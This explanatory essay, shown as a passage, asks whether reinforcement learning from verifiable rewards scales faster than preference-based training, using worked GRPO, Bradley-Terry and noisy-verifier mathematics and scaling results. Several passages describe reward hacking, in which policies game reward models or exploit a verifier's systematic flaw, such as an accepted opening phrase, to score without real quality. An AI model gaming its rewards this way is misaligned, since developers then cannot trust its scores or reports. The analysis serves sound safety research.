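# Verifiable rewards for skills and noisy human feedback for values: do they scale alike?

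## Checked answers and human judgements as training signals

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for training a large language model after it has learned to predict text. In RLVR, a program checks each of the model's replies against a fixed standard, such as an answer key or a suite of software tests. In RLHF, a second model scores the replies, having been trained on human judgements to predict which replies people tend to prefer. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, and have long relied on RLHF to shape much of a model's conduct, including what it refuses to do. Researchers disagree about whether training on judgements can keep improving as fast as training on checks when developers use more computing power and data for both. If it can't, models may become more capable without becoming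 correspondingly more trustworthy.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible reply. This makes it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Further training changes those probabilities. The model generates several replies to one prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number (the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then generates the next batch of replies.

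Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write a good reply for the model to imitate. But the model must sometimes produce a good reply unaided, because the algorithm cannot reinforce one that never appears. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes RLVR as taking behaviour that works only occasionally in the original model and making it robust.

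The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert worked on. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The algorithms are otherwise the same, so any difference in how the two kinds of training scale must come from the scores or the supply of prompts.

### One training step on a maths problem

Suppose the prompt, an example from Lambert, asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The right answer is 77. The policy writes eight solutions, and three end in 77. Of the other five, one counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, and another leaves out 2 and gets 75. The verifier, here a few lines of code, extracts the final number from each solution, compares it with the answer key, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

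A reward of 1 means more on a problem the model usually fails than on one it usually solves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes account of this by comparing each solution with the others in its group. The advantage of solution *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, is

A*ᵢ* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

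The mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct solution therefore has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct solutions and lowers it for those in the five wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. A rule called clipping limits how far a single update can usefully change any one token's probability. Since the verifier checks only the final number, a solution that reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same +1.29 as a sound one.

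If only one of the eight solutions had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. Under GRPO, if all eight had been right or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) works around this by updating only on problems with mixed results. Many developers filter their problems in advance for the same reason. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the usual range as problems that the model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time. As the model improves, its old problems leave that range and someone has to supply harder ones.

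The scores take very little effort to produce. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on an early open-weight reasoning model, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. The run produced more than five million scored solutions, and no person had to read any of them. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

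### From comparisons to a reward model

No answer key exists for a clear explanation of an economic concept. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed the same difficulty with simulated robots. People could recognise a good backflip, but it was unclear how to write a formula for one. A person could not score every attempt, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a model to predict human judgements from a modest number of examples, then used it to score the attempts. Each judgement compared two short clips, which people found easier than giving absolute marks. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

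OpenAI applied the method to assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The work had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example replies, and OpenAI fine-tuned a pre-trained model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 preference comparisons. OpenAI used the rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number.
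3. The policy wrote replies to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards replies that the reward model scored highly. This stage used no new human labels.

The second stage needs a rule that connects choices with scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

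P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts each player's chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If the reward model gives A a lead of one point and the labeller picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the correction is larger.

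The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a reward-model score has no natural zero. When the gap between two scores is wide, the formula predicts a near-certain choice, but real labellers make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%.

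A reward model is an approximation that developers fit to a limited sample of replies. A policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find replies that score well for bad reasons, and then the score rises while true quality falls. This is over-optimisation, and the standard precaution against it is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. InstructGPT's reward for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* was in essence

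R = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the replies that the policy writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. If training has made some reply a thousand times likelier than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 6.9. With β at 0.04, the reply then has to score about 0.28 points higher to make up for the penalty.

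Developers tend to weaken this penalty when a program does the scoring. *DeepSeekMath*, which combined GRPO with a learned reward model, set the coefficient at 0.04. The *DeepSeek-R1* run on rule-based rewards set it at 0.001 and also replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. Other settings differed too, so the comparison is rough. According to Lambert, developers now usually omit the penalty when training on single-turn maths problems, because verifiable rewards resist over-optimisation, but are bringing it back for long tasks with many actions. A weaker penalty lets the model move further from its starting policy, which is one reason to expect RLVR to make better use of extra compute.

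### Skills and values are a separate distinction

"Verifiable" and "judged" describe where a training score comes from, while "skill" and "values" describe what the training is for. All four combinations exist, though writers on this subject often treat "verifiable" as another word for skill and "judged" as another word for values.

| | A program can check it | Someone has to judge it |
|---|---|---|
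| **Skill** | Is this proof valid? | Is this essay good? |
| **Value** | Does the model report its confidence accurately? | Was this refusal right? |

Writing formal proofs is the clearest case of a verifiable skill. The model writes a proof in a language that a proof checker can read, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Essay writing is also a skill, but it has no equivalent of the proof checker. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains models to mark essays and comment on them, observes that no single yes-or-no rule can determine the quality of the comments. It uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted requirements, and the reward depends on which of them the reply satisfies. A person or a model still has to decide whether the reply meets each requirement.

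The accurate reporting of confidence belongs to honesty. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Ordinary RLVR provides no incentive for this, since a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and an admission of ignorance earns the same zero as an error. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer and changed the reward to

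R = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a long-established measure of forecasts. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². A model with a 30% chance of being right can thus expect 0.09 if it says 30%, and −0.40 if it claims certainty. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

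The method worked well on the task it was trained for. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary RLVR and 0.03 with the new reward, at almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). The training used no preference comparisons. The success is narrow, though, because the reward needs questions with known answers. Nor does the reward separate the skill of knowing one's limits from the disposition to report them. Calibration also transfers imperfectly. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the same reward and measured a gap of 0.16 on maths benchmarks but 0.22 on other kinds of question. Their refinement reduced the gaps to 0.15 and 0.17.

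Refusals are harder to judge because the same request can come from users with different intentions. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who may be planning a holiday show or building explosives. The technical paper of the same title, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), warns that training a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright can make it brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. OpenAI now trains for the most helpful reply that stays within safety limits, which still requires a judgement, but of the reply instead of the request. A program can answer the easier question of whether a reply is a refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), an automatic classifier matched human labels about as well as the annotators matched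 one another, but its labels don't show whether the model should have refused.

### Verifiability is a matter of degree

The cases above differ in how checkable they are, and effort can change how checkable a task is. The best-known treatment is AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but can be checked in moments. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

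Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the score can rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

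A formal proof has the first four properties. Reported confidence has all five wherever an answer key exists. A refusal in a doubtful case lacks the first, because reasonable people disagree about whether to refuse, and it probably lacks the fourth. A classifier could score refusals in seconds and by the million, so for values, speed is less of an obstacle than knowing what the score means.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for code. Rubrics extend the idea to writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, concludes that breaking quality into separate criteria makes it tractable to check where there is no verifiable reward, and that rubrics also strengthen training where there is one.

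A reward model is also prepared in advance. People supply judgements once, and the model reuses them on any number of replies. The answer 77 remains correct however the policy changes, but a reward model is trained on replies from earlier policies, and its scores become less trustworthy as the new policy writes different kinds of replies. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise the current policy, and describes retraining it as the policy develops. Test suites fall between checked answers and reward models, because a faulty program can pass a finite set of tests.

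Lambert calls the clean division between RLHF and RLVR useful for teaching but rare in real training. For example, the final training stage of *DeepSeek-R1* combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with two reward models. One was trained for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons judged by another language model instead of people. The other was trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

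### The argument that values will fall behind

The concern about uneven scaling rests on four premises:

1. Gains from verifiable rewards continue predictably as compute grows.
2. Error, disagreement and cost limit preference signals, so their gains level off sooner.
3. Developers can train values only through such signals.
4. More skill training changes a model's behaviour enough that value training must grow with it.

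Different people have argued for different parts of the claim. Wei supports the first part by predicting that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argues in his essay *Verifiability* that models improve rapidly, possibly beyond the best human experts, at tasks they can practise with many attempts and an automatic reward, while other tasks lag. Both describe which tasks AI will master, but neither gives a curve relating gains to compute, so the word "predictably" needs separate support from scaling experiments.

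Karpathy also stated a version of the second premise in August 2024, in remarks that Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that RLHF cannot run for long before the policy learns to game it. DeepSeek's practice a few months later fits this description. The last stage of training for *DeepSeek-R1* ran for 1,700 steps, and the company used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking, in which outputs score highly without having the intended quality. Gaming and label noise are separate problems, however. More careful labelling would reduce errors in the comparisons but might still leave a reward model that a strong policy can exploit. A shortage of labels would slow progress even if the policy never exploited the reward model.

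The case for the third premise usually starts with the reason RLHF exists. According to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, many objectives are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward. That claim is weaker than the premise's "only", which the calibration experiments already contradict. Developers can also train values on written documents, without comparisons. A defensible version of the premise is that most of what people mean by good conduct has no answer key, and that the alternatives to preference training do not yet replace it.

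Damani and colleagues supply some evidence for the fourth premise. When they trained a model on HotpotQA for correctness alone and tested it on six other sets of questions, its calibration gap widened from 0.40 to 0.46. With the confidence term in the reward, the gap fell to 0.21. Lee and Lee found a larger effect in one of their models, from 0.34 to 0.48, and almost none in another, from 0.49 to 0.50. Skill training can therefore damage a trait that developers care about, at least in small models. But overconfidence is very different from deception, and in the same experiments a small change to the reward repaired most of the damage. The experiments do not show that the repair must grow with skill training, which the premise requires.

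The first two premises, if true, show only that skills improve for longer than values do. That would be harmless if a modest amount of value training were enough for a model of any ability, as it might be if good conduct generalises well from few examples. The fourth premise rules this out, and the third rules out another way for developers to catch up. The argument therefore fails if good conduct survives skill training or if developers have some other way to instil it, even if preference training scales poorly.

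### What "keeping pace" could mean

The conclusion that value training will fail to keep pace has at least three readings, and they can come apart.

In the simplest sense, the two kinds of training "scale alike" if they receive equal compute. This is easy to measure but is little guide to results. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only a minority of the steps in its final stage because it judged that more would do harm, so a larger share would not have indicated better values.

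On a second reading, each doubling of effort should improve conduct as much as it improves skill. But skill gains usually appear as a percentage of problems solved, and conduct gains as reward-model scores or the share of comparisons a model wins, with no fixed way to convert between them. Researchers can still compare the shapes of the two curves to see which flattens first, and the second premise requires only that comparison.

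The third reading is the most relevant to safety. Under it, value training keeps pace if the rate of bad behaviour, such as lying or cheating on a task, stays stable or falls as the model becomes more capable. This doesn't require deciding how much improvement in conduct should match a given gain in skill. Value training could level off and still keep pace in this sense, if the rate was already low enough and skill training did not raise it again.

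Even so, it matters whether the rate is measured per step or per task. Suppose a model misbehaves with a probability of 0.1% at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one incident is about 1% over a task of ten steps and about 63% over a task of a thousand. As a model takes on longer tasks, its rate per step must fall just to keep its rate per task constant.

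## Mathematical models of learning from noisy rewards

The second premise is that error, disagreement and cost together limit preference signals. A mathematical model can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed. In the models below, random error mostly slows learning, and gains from a fixed stock of comparisons flatten even if every label is right. These results depend on the models' assumptions, and experiments are needed to test whether real labellers and verifiers behave as assumed.

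### How much one label is worth

People make mistakes when they compare replies. The contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which also cites a figure of 73% for researchers on an earlier project. Suppose that every comparison has a single right answer and that each annotator independently finds it with probability *a*. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

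P(agree) = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 73% then implies that *a* is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the true value of *a* is lower.

Information theory puts a value on such a label. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If either reply in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, a label of accuracy *a* carries 1 − H(*a*) bits, where

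H(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

measures the uncertainty that remains. At 84% accuracy this comes to about 0.36 bits. By this measure, it takes almost three human labels to match one flawless label.

Counting bits of information can be a fair guide to how much damage random noise does. *Who Said What* (2017) includes a test on handwritten digits with labels that were right only 20% of the time. The bit count predicted that 60,000 of these labels would be as useful as about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

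A checked answer can also carry less than one bit. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains in *bits per sample*, a model that learns only whether it passed can gain no more information than its uncertainty about passing. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. The rewards for *k* solutions to a problem carry *k* times the entropy of one reward, which is at most *k* bits. A perfect check gives 1 bit on a problem that the model solves half the time, about 0.72 bits at a pass rate of 20%, and about 0.29 bits at 5%. A human comparison of two evenly matched replies thus gives the model slightly more information than a perfect check on a very hard problem.

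Bits also differ in how useful they are. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats information as a means to reward, with its own benefits and drawbacks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on so few bits. A verdict of success or failure bears directly on the task, unlike most of what a model learns from predicting text. A preference label may be less informative about the intended value, since an annotator who prefers a reply for its tone reveals little about its honesty.

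Checks therefore provide perhaps two or three times as much information as human comparisons on problems of suitable difficulty. The gap in cost and supply is far wider. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, relied on fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced about 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. The *DeepSeek-R1* run described earlier used more than five million scored solutions. At the Skywork annotators' pace, that many comparisons would take over 30 years, although they would cost only about $0.5 million to $3.7 million.

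A large company could pay that bill and hire more people, but waiting for the labels during training is a harder problem. The Skywork annotators took ten seconds to five minutes per pair. At that rate, 512 comparisons, one for each solution in a single step of the *DeepSeek-R1* run, would take about 1.4 to 43 hours of work. A reward model removes the wait but relies on older comparisons.

### Random errors change the speed of learning

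Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors in a reward merely slow training down or also change where it ends up. In their model, a verifier marks each reply right or wrong. It rewards a wrong reply with probability FP (the false-positive rate) and fails to reward a right one with probability FN (the false-negative rate). A right reply therefore earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

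J = 1 − FP − FN

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0.

GRPO compares each reply's reward with the average of its group, so this difference drives learning. If a share *w* of the policy's replies is wrong, the average reward is (1 − FN) − J*w*. Subtracting it leaves +J*w* for a right reply and −J(1 − *w*) for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, these values would be +*w* and −(1 − *w*), so random errors multiply the signal by J.

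In the maths problem from the previous section, three of eight solutions were right. If the verifier has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7. Right solutions earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the group average is 0.4625. Right solutions score 0.4375 above that average and wrong ones 0.2625 below it. A perfect verifier would put them 0.625 above and 0.375 below, so the errors shrink both distances to 70% of what they would be. The verifier will misjudge some groups, but on average training still pushes in the right direction.

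If the verifier rewarded 50% of the right solutions and 50% of the wrong ones, J would be zero and the policy would drift randomly. If it rewarded 60% of the wrong ones instead, J would be −0.1 and training would make the model more likely to produce wrong solutions.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, *s*. With this included, Rad and colleagues' equation for the share of wrong replies is

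d*w*/d*t* = −η · (J/*s*) · *w*²(1 − *w*)²

where *t* counts training steps and η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. When J is positive, the share of wrong replies falls towards zero, however small J is. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Hence the paper's slogan that noise affects the "rate" of learning and not its "fate".

This result weakens the part of the second premise that rests on error. Suppose a person marked replies as right or wrong with the 84% accuracy estimated above, erring equally often in each direction. J would be 0.68, and by this model the person would be a usable verifier, though training would take about one and a half times as many steps as with an answer key. The real slowdown would be somewhat larger, because the equation describes average movement and leaves out random variation. Chance fluctuations shrink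 only with the square root of the number of samples, so a signal 0.68 times as strong needs about 2.2 times as many samples to stand out equally clearly. But a constant multiple of this kind slows learning without limiting how far it can eventually go.

Rad and colleagues tested the model on Python programming problems, using 10,239 for training and 594 for validation. They treated the overall result of each program's unit tests as correct and flipped it at random at chosen rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which initially solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

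| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning followed the sign of J, as the model predicts, and a J of only −0.1 almost completely destroyed the policy's ability. The evidence about "fate" is weaker, because every noisy run finished below the clean one and 1,410 steps are too few to show whether the curves would eventually meet. Rad and colleagues remain agnostic about this.

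The two settings with a J of 0.3 also differed, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation in the equation can explain this. When right solutions are rare, a verifier with many false positives rewards most of the group, and its rewards vary mainly for reasons unrelated to correctness. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, and treating all problems as equally hard, J/*s* is about 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. The model predicts that false negatives do more harm late in training, when the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² without them but only 1/*t* with them.

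Several assumptions stand behind the result:

- The chance of an error depends only on whether the reply is right, so no style of reply is better than another at fooling the verifier.
- The policy already finds a right answer some of the time.
- Updates are small and use fresh replies from the current policy.
- Each problem develops separately, with no transfer of learning between problems.
- Training has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

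The absence of a KL penalty matters most for preference training. With a penalty, training settles where the pull towards the starting policy balances the push from the reward. That push is proportional to J, so a noisier reward leaves the policy with more wrong replies, however long training lasts. RLHF usually uses stronger penalties, so random label noise could lower the policy's final quality as well as slow its training.

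Outside tests have mostly found a similar tolerance for noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak reward fell only from 0.89 to 0.85 as both error rates rose from 5% to 40%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found no increase in wrong solutions with naturally incomplete test suites. But the formula can fail. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a Llama model that collapsed when J was still 0.4.

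### Gains from a fixed stock of comparisons

Rad and colleagues' verifier scores every reply that the policy writes, whereas RLHF usually relies on a fixed stock of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true quality such a stock can buy. They concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

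Their model gives every possible reply a true reward, drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given reply suits any given prompt with probability *p*, which represents how far comparisons made on some prompts help with others. The policy sees the comparisons, receives a prompt and picks a suitable reply. Its average gain over the starting policy can be no more than

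σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)))

The proof combines a limit from the budget with a limit from the data. The starting policy chooses without information about rewards, so the reward of its choice follows the original normal distribution. Raising the mean of this distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), so a budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The data limit depends on how many replies are compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the labels carry no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. About 2*p*M of the compared replies suit a typical prompt, and the policy can do no better than to pick the best of them. Finding a reply *x* standard deviations above average takes roughly e^(*x*²/2) attempts, so the best of N replies is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Setting N = 1 + 2*p*M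 gives the bound, where the extra 1 allows the policy to fall back on an average reply.

Suppose that *p* is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, about 200 of the compared replies suit a typical prompt, and the data bound is √(2 ln 201) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations. A million comparisons raise the bound to √(2 ln 20,001) ≈ 4.5, and 100 million would raise it only to about 5.4. The useful divergence budget also grows slowly, from about 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons to 9.9 with a million. A policy that exceeds this budget moves beyond what the comparisons can guide and risks the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2023.

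This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that preference gains level off, but it doesn't depend on label noise, since the upper bound is the same when every label is right. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve this kind of growth, up to a constant factor, whether the labels are perfect or contain the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. Their method selects about √(2M) replies, compares every pair once and ranks the replies by the share of comparisons they win, which lets random errors average out. More careful annotators could improve the constant but would not stop the curve from flattening.

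In an experimental test, Aouad and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 70 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. Another language model wrote 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large reward model compared 300,000 pairs of these replies. Smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 candidate replies to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average true reward each small model reached with any number of candidates.

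A curve of the form *a* + *b*√(ln M) fitted these peaks closely. With error-free labels, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²), while a straight line in M explained only 57% for the smallest model. Adding Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels, about twice the error rate estimated above for InstructGPT's contractors, but the same curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation. Replacing best-of-N selection with an idealised form of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty made little difference.

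These figures make the exact formula look more certain than it is. A curve in ln M fit almost as well for the smallest model (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Over the range tested, √(ln M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6, so many gently flattening curves would look alike. The researchers also fitted *a* and *b* to the data, so they tested the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gains. They did not train a policy or use human preferences.

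The theory also differs from the experiment. In the proof, labels carry no information about replies outside the dataset, but the small reward models had never seen any of the replies they chose among and succeeded by generalising from other prompts. The theory accounts for generalisation only through the single number *p*. The bound does not rule out that, in real systems, a reward model that learned why people prefer some replies could in principle do better than one that only memorised which replies had won.

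Aouad and colleagues do not discuss verifiable rewards, so applying their bound to RLVR is an inference. The data limit exists because most replies never receive a label. A verifier can label every reply the policy writes, at any stage of training, which removes the data limit and leaves only the limit set by K. Progress from selection alone would still be slow, because picking the best of N replies produces a divergence of about ln N − 1, so the gain would grow only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts. Reinforcement learning can do better because it updates the policy, so the next attempts come from an improved policy.

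A pass-or-fail reward also has a maximum, unlike a normally distributed one. Turning a 5% pass rate into certain success requires a divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0, after which more training on that problem can't raise the reward. The gains from RLVR could therefore also level off if harder problems with reliable checks ran out. On this reading, a verifier's main advantage is that it can label new outputs as the policy changes. Preference training would share much of this advantage if people or other models could judge new replies quickly enough.

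### What the models leave out

Aouad and colleagues assume that the choice of pairs uses no information about the rewards, which excludes collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. In the example above, doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the data bound only from about 3.3 to 3.5 standard deviations. But a developer could train on the first 10,000 and collect the next 10,000 on replies from the improved policy. If the new replies varied as much as the old ones, the second batch could add up to another 3.3 standard deviations. That much variation would be hard to maintain, because Rad and colleagues' equations predict that GRPO will concentrate on whichever successful approach was most common at the start, leaving less variation to select from.

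Developers can also choose more carefully which pairs to show and which annotators to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as a problem of experimental design. The simple formulas above treat all annotators as equally reliable. The review's more detailed models let reliability vary between annotators, though many still assume that each annotator is equally reliable on every subject.

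Systematic error is a more serious omission. If a verifier's only mistake is to accept any reply with a certain opening phrase, and 10% of the policy's replies begin that way, the false-positive rate is 10%, J is 0.9, and Rad and colleagues' model predicts fast learning. But the policy can earn more reward by using the phrase more often. Once every reply begins with it, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that no equivalent theory yet exists for errors that a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO.

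Extra compute doesn't solve this problem. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes the general point that more data and compute can overcome variance but not bias. So the second premise may still be right about error if the errors in human judgements and reward models follow patterns that a policy can find. Verifiers with exploitable faults would have the same weakness.

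Finally, all these calculations assume there is a fact about which reply is better. The estimate of 84% accuracy also assumes that every disagreement comes from a labeller's mistake. But labellers would agree just as often if they made no mistakes and the population split 84 to 16 on every comparison. More labels would then measure the split more precisely without determining whose view the model should follow. FP, FN and J would have no definite values until someone decided that.

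## Scaling experiments with verifiable rewards

The first premise is that gains from verifiable rewards continue predictably as compute grows. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) defines a trend as predictable if researchers can measure it at small budgets and extrapolate it to larger ones. In experiments with open models, performance is predictable in this sense for a given model and set of problems, but it levels off. Further progress then depends on harder problems, new environments or a larger model, and its pace is much harder to forecast.

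### The ScaleRL curve

The most thorough public test is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of these problems, and every 100 steps the model attempted each of the 1,000 sixteen times. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

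R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 0.30, has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its midpoint after 5,000 GPU-hours. The table gives the pass rate for two values of B.

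| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 20,000 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 80,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With B at 1, the first 5,000 hours add as much as all later training. Close to the ceiling, each doubling of compute roughly halves the remaining gap. With B at 2, each doubling cuts the gap to about a quarter, so the model gets as far in 20,000 hours as it would in 80,000 with B at 1.

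Khatri and colleagues combined their best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training often departs from it. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, did much worse when fitted to the same hours, predicting that the model would eventually solve every problem. They also forecast a run on Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, from its first 16,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast remained accurate up to 45,000.

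However, predicting the effect of one more doubling of compute is a modest test. On the B = 1 curve above, the second 50,000 hours would add only about 0.013 to the pass rate. Repeat runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences smaller than 0.02 as noise.

### What moves the ceiling

Some design choices change how high the curve eventually goes, while others change only how fast it gets there. Early results can be a poor guide to which is which. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on reply length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up higher. Larger batches had a similar effect.

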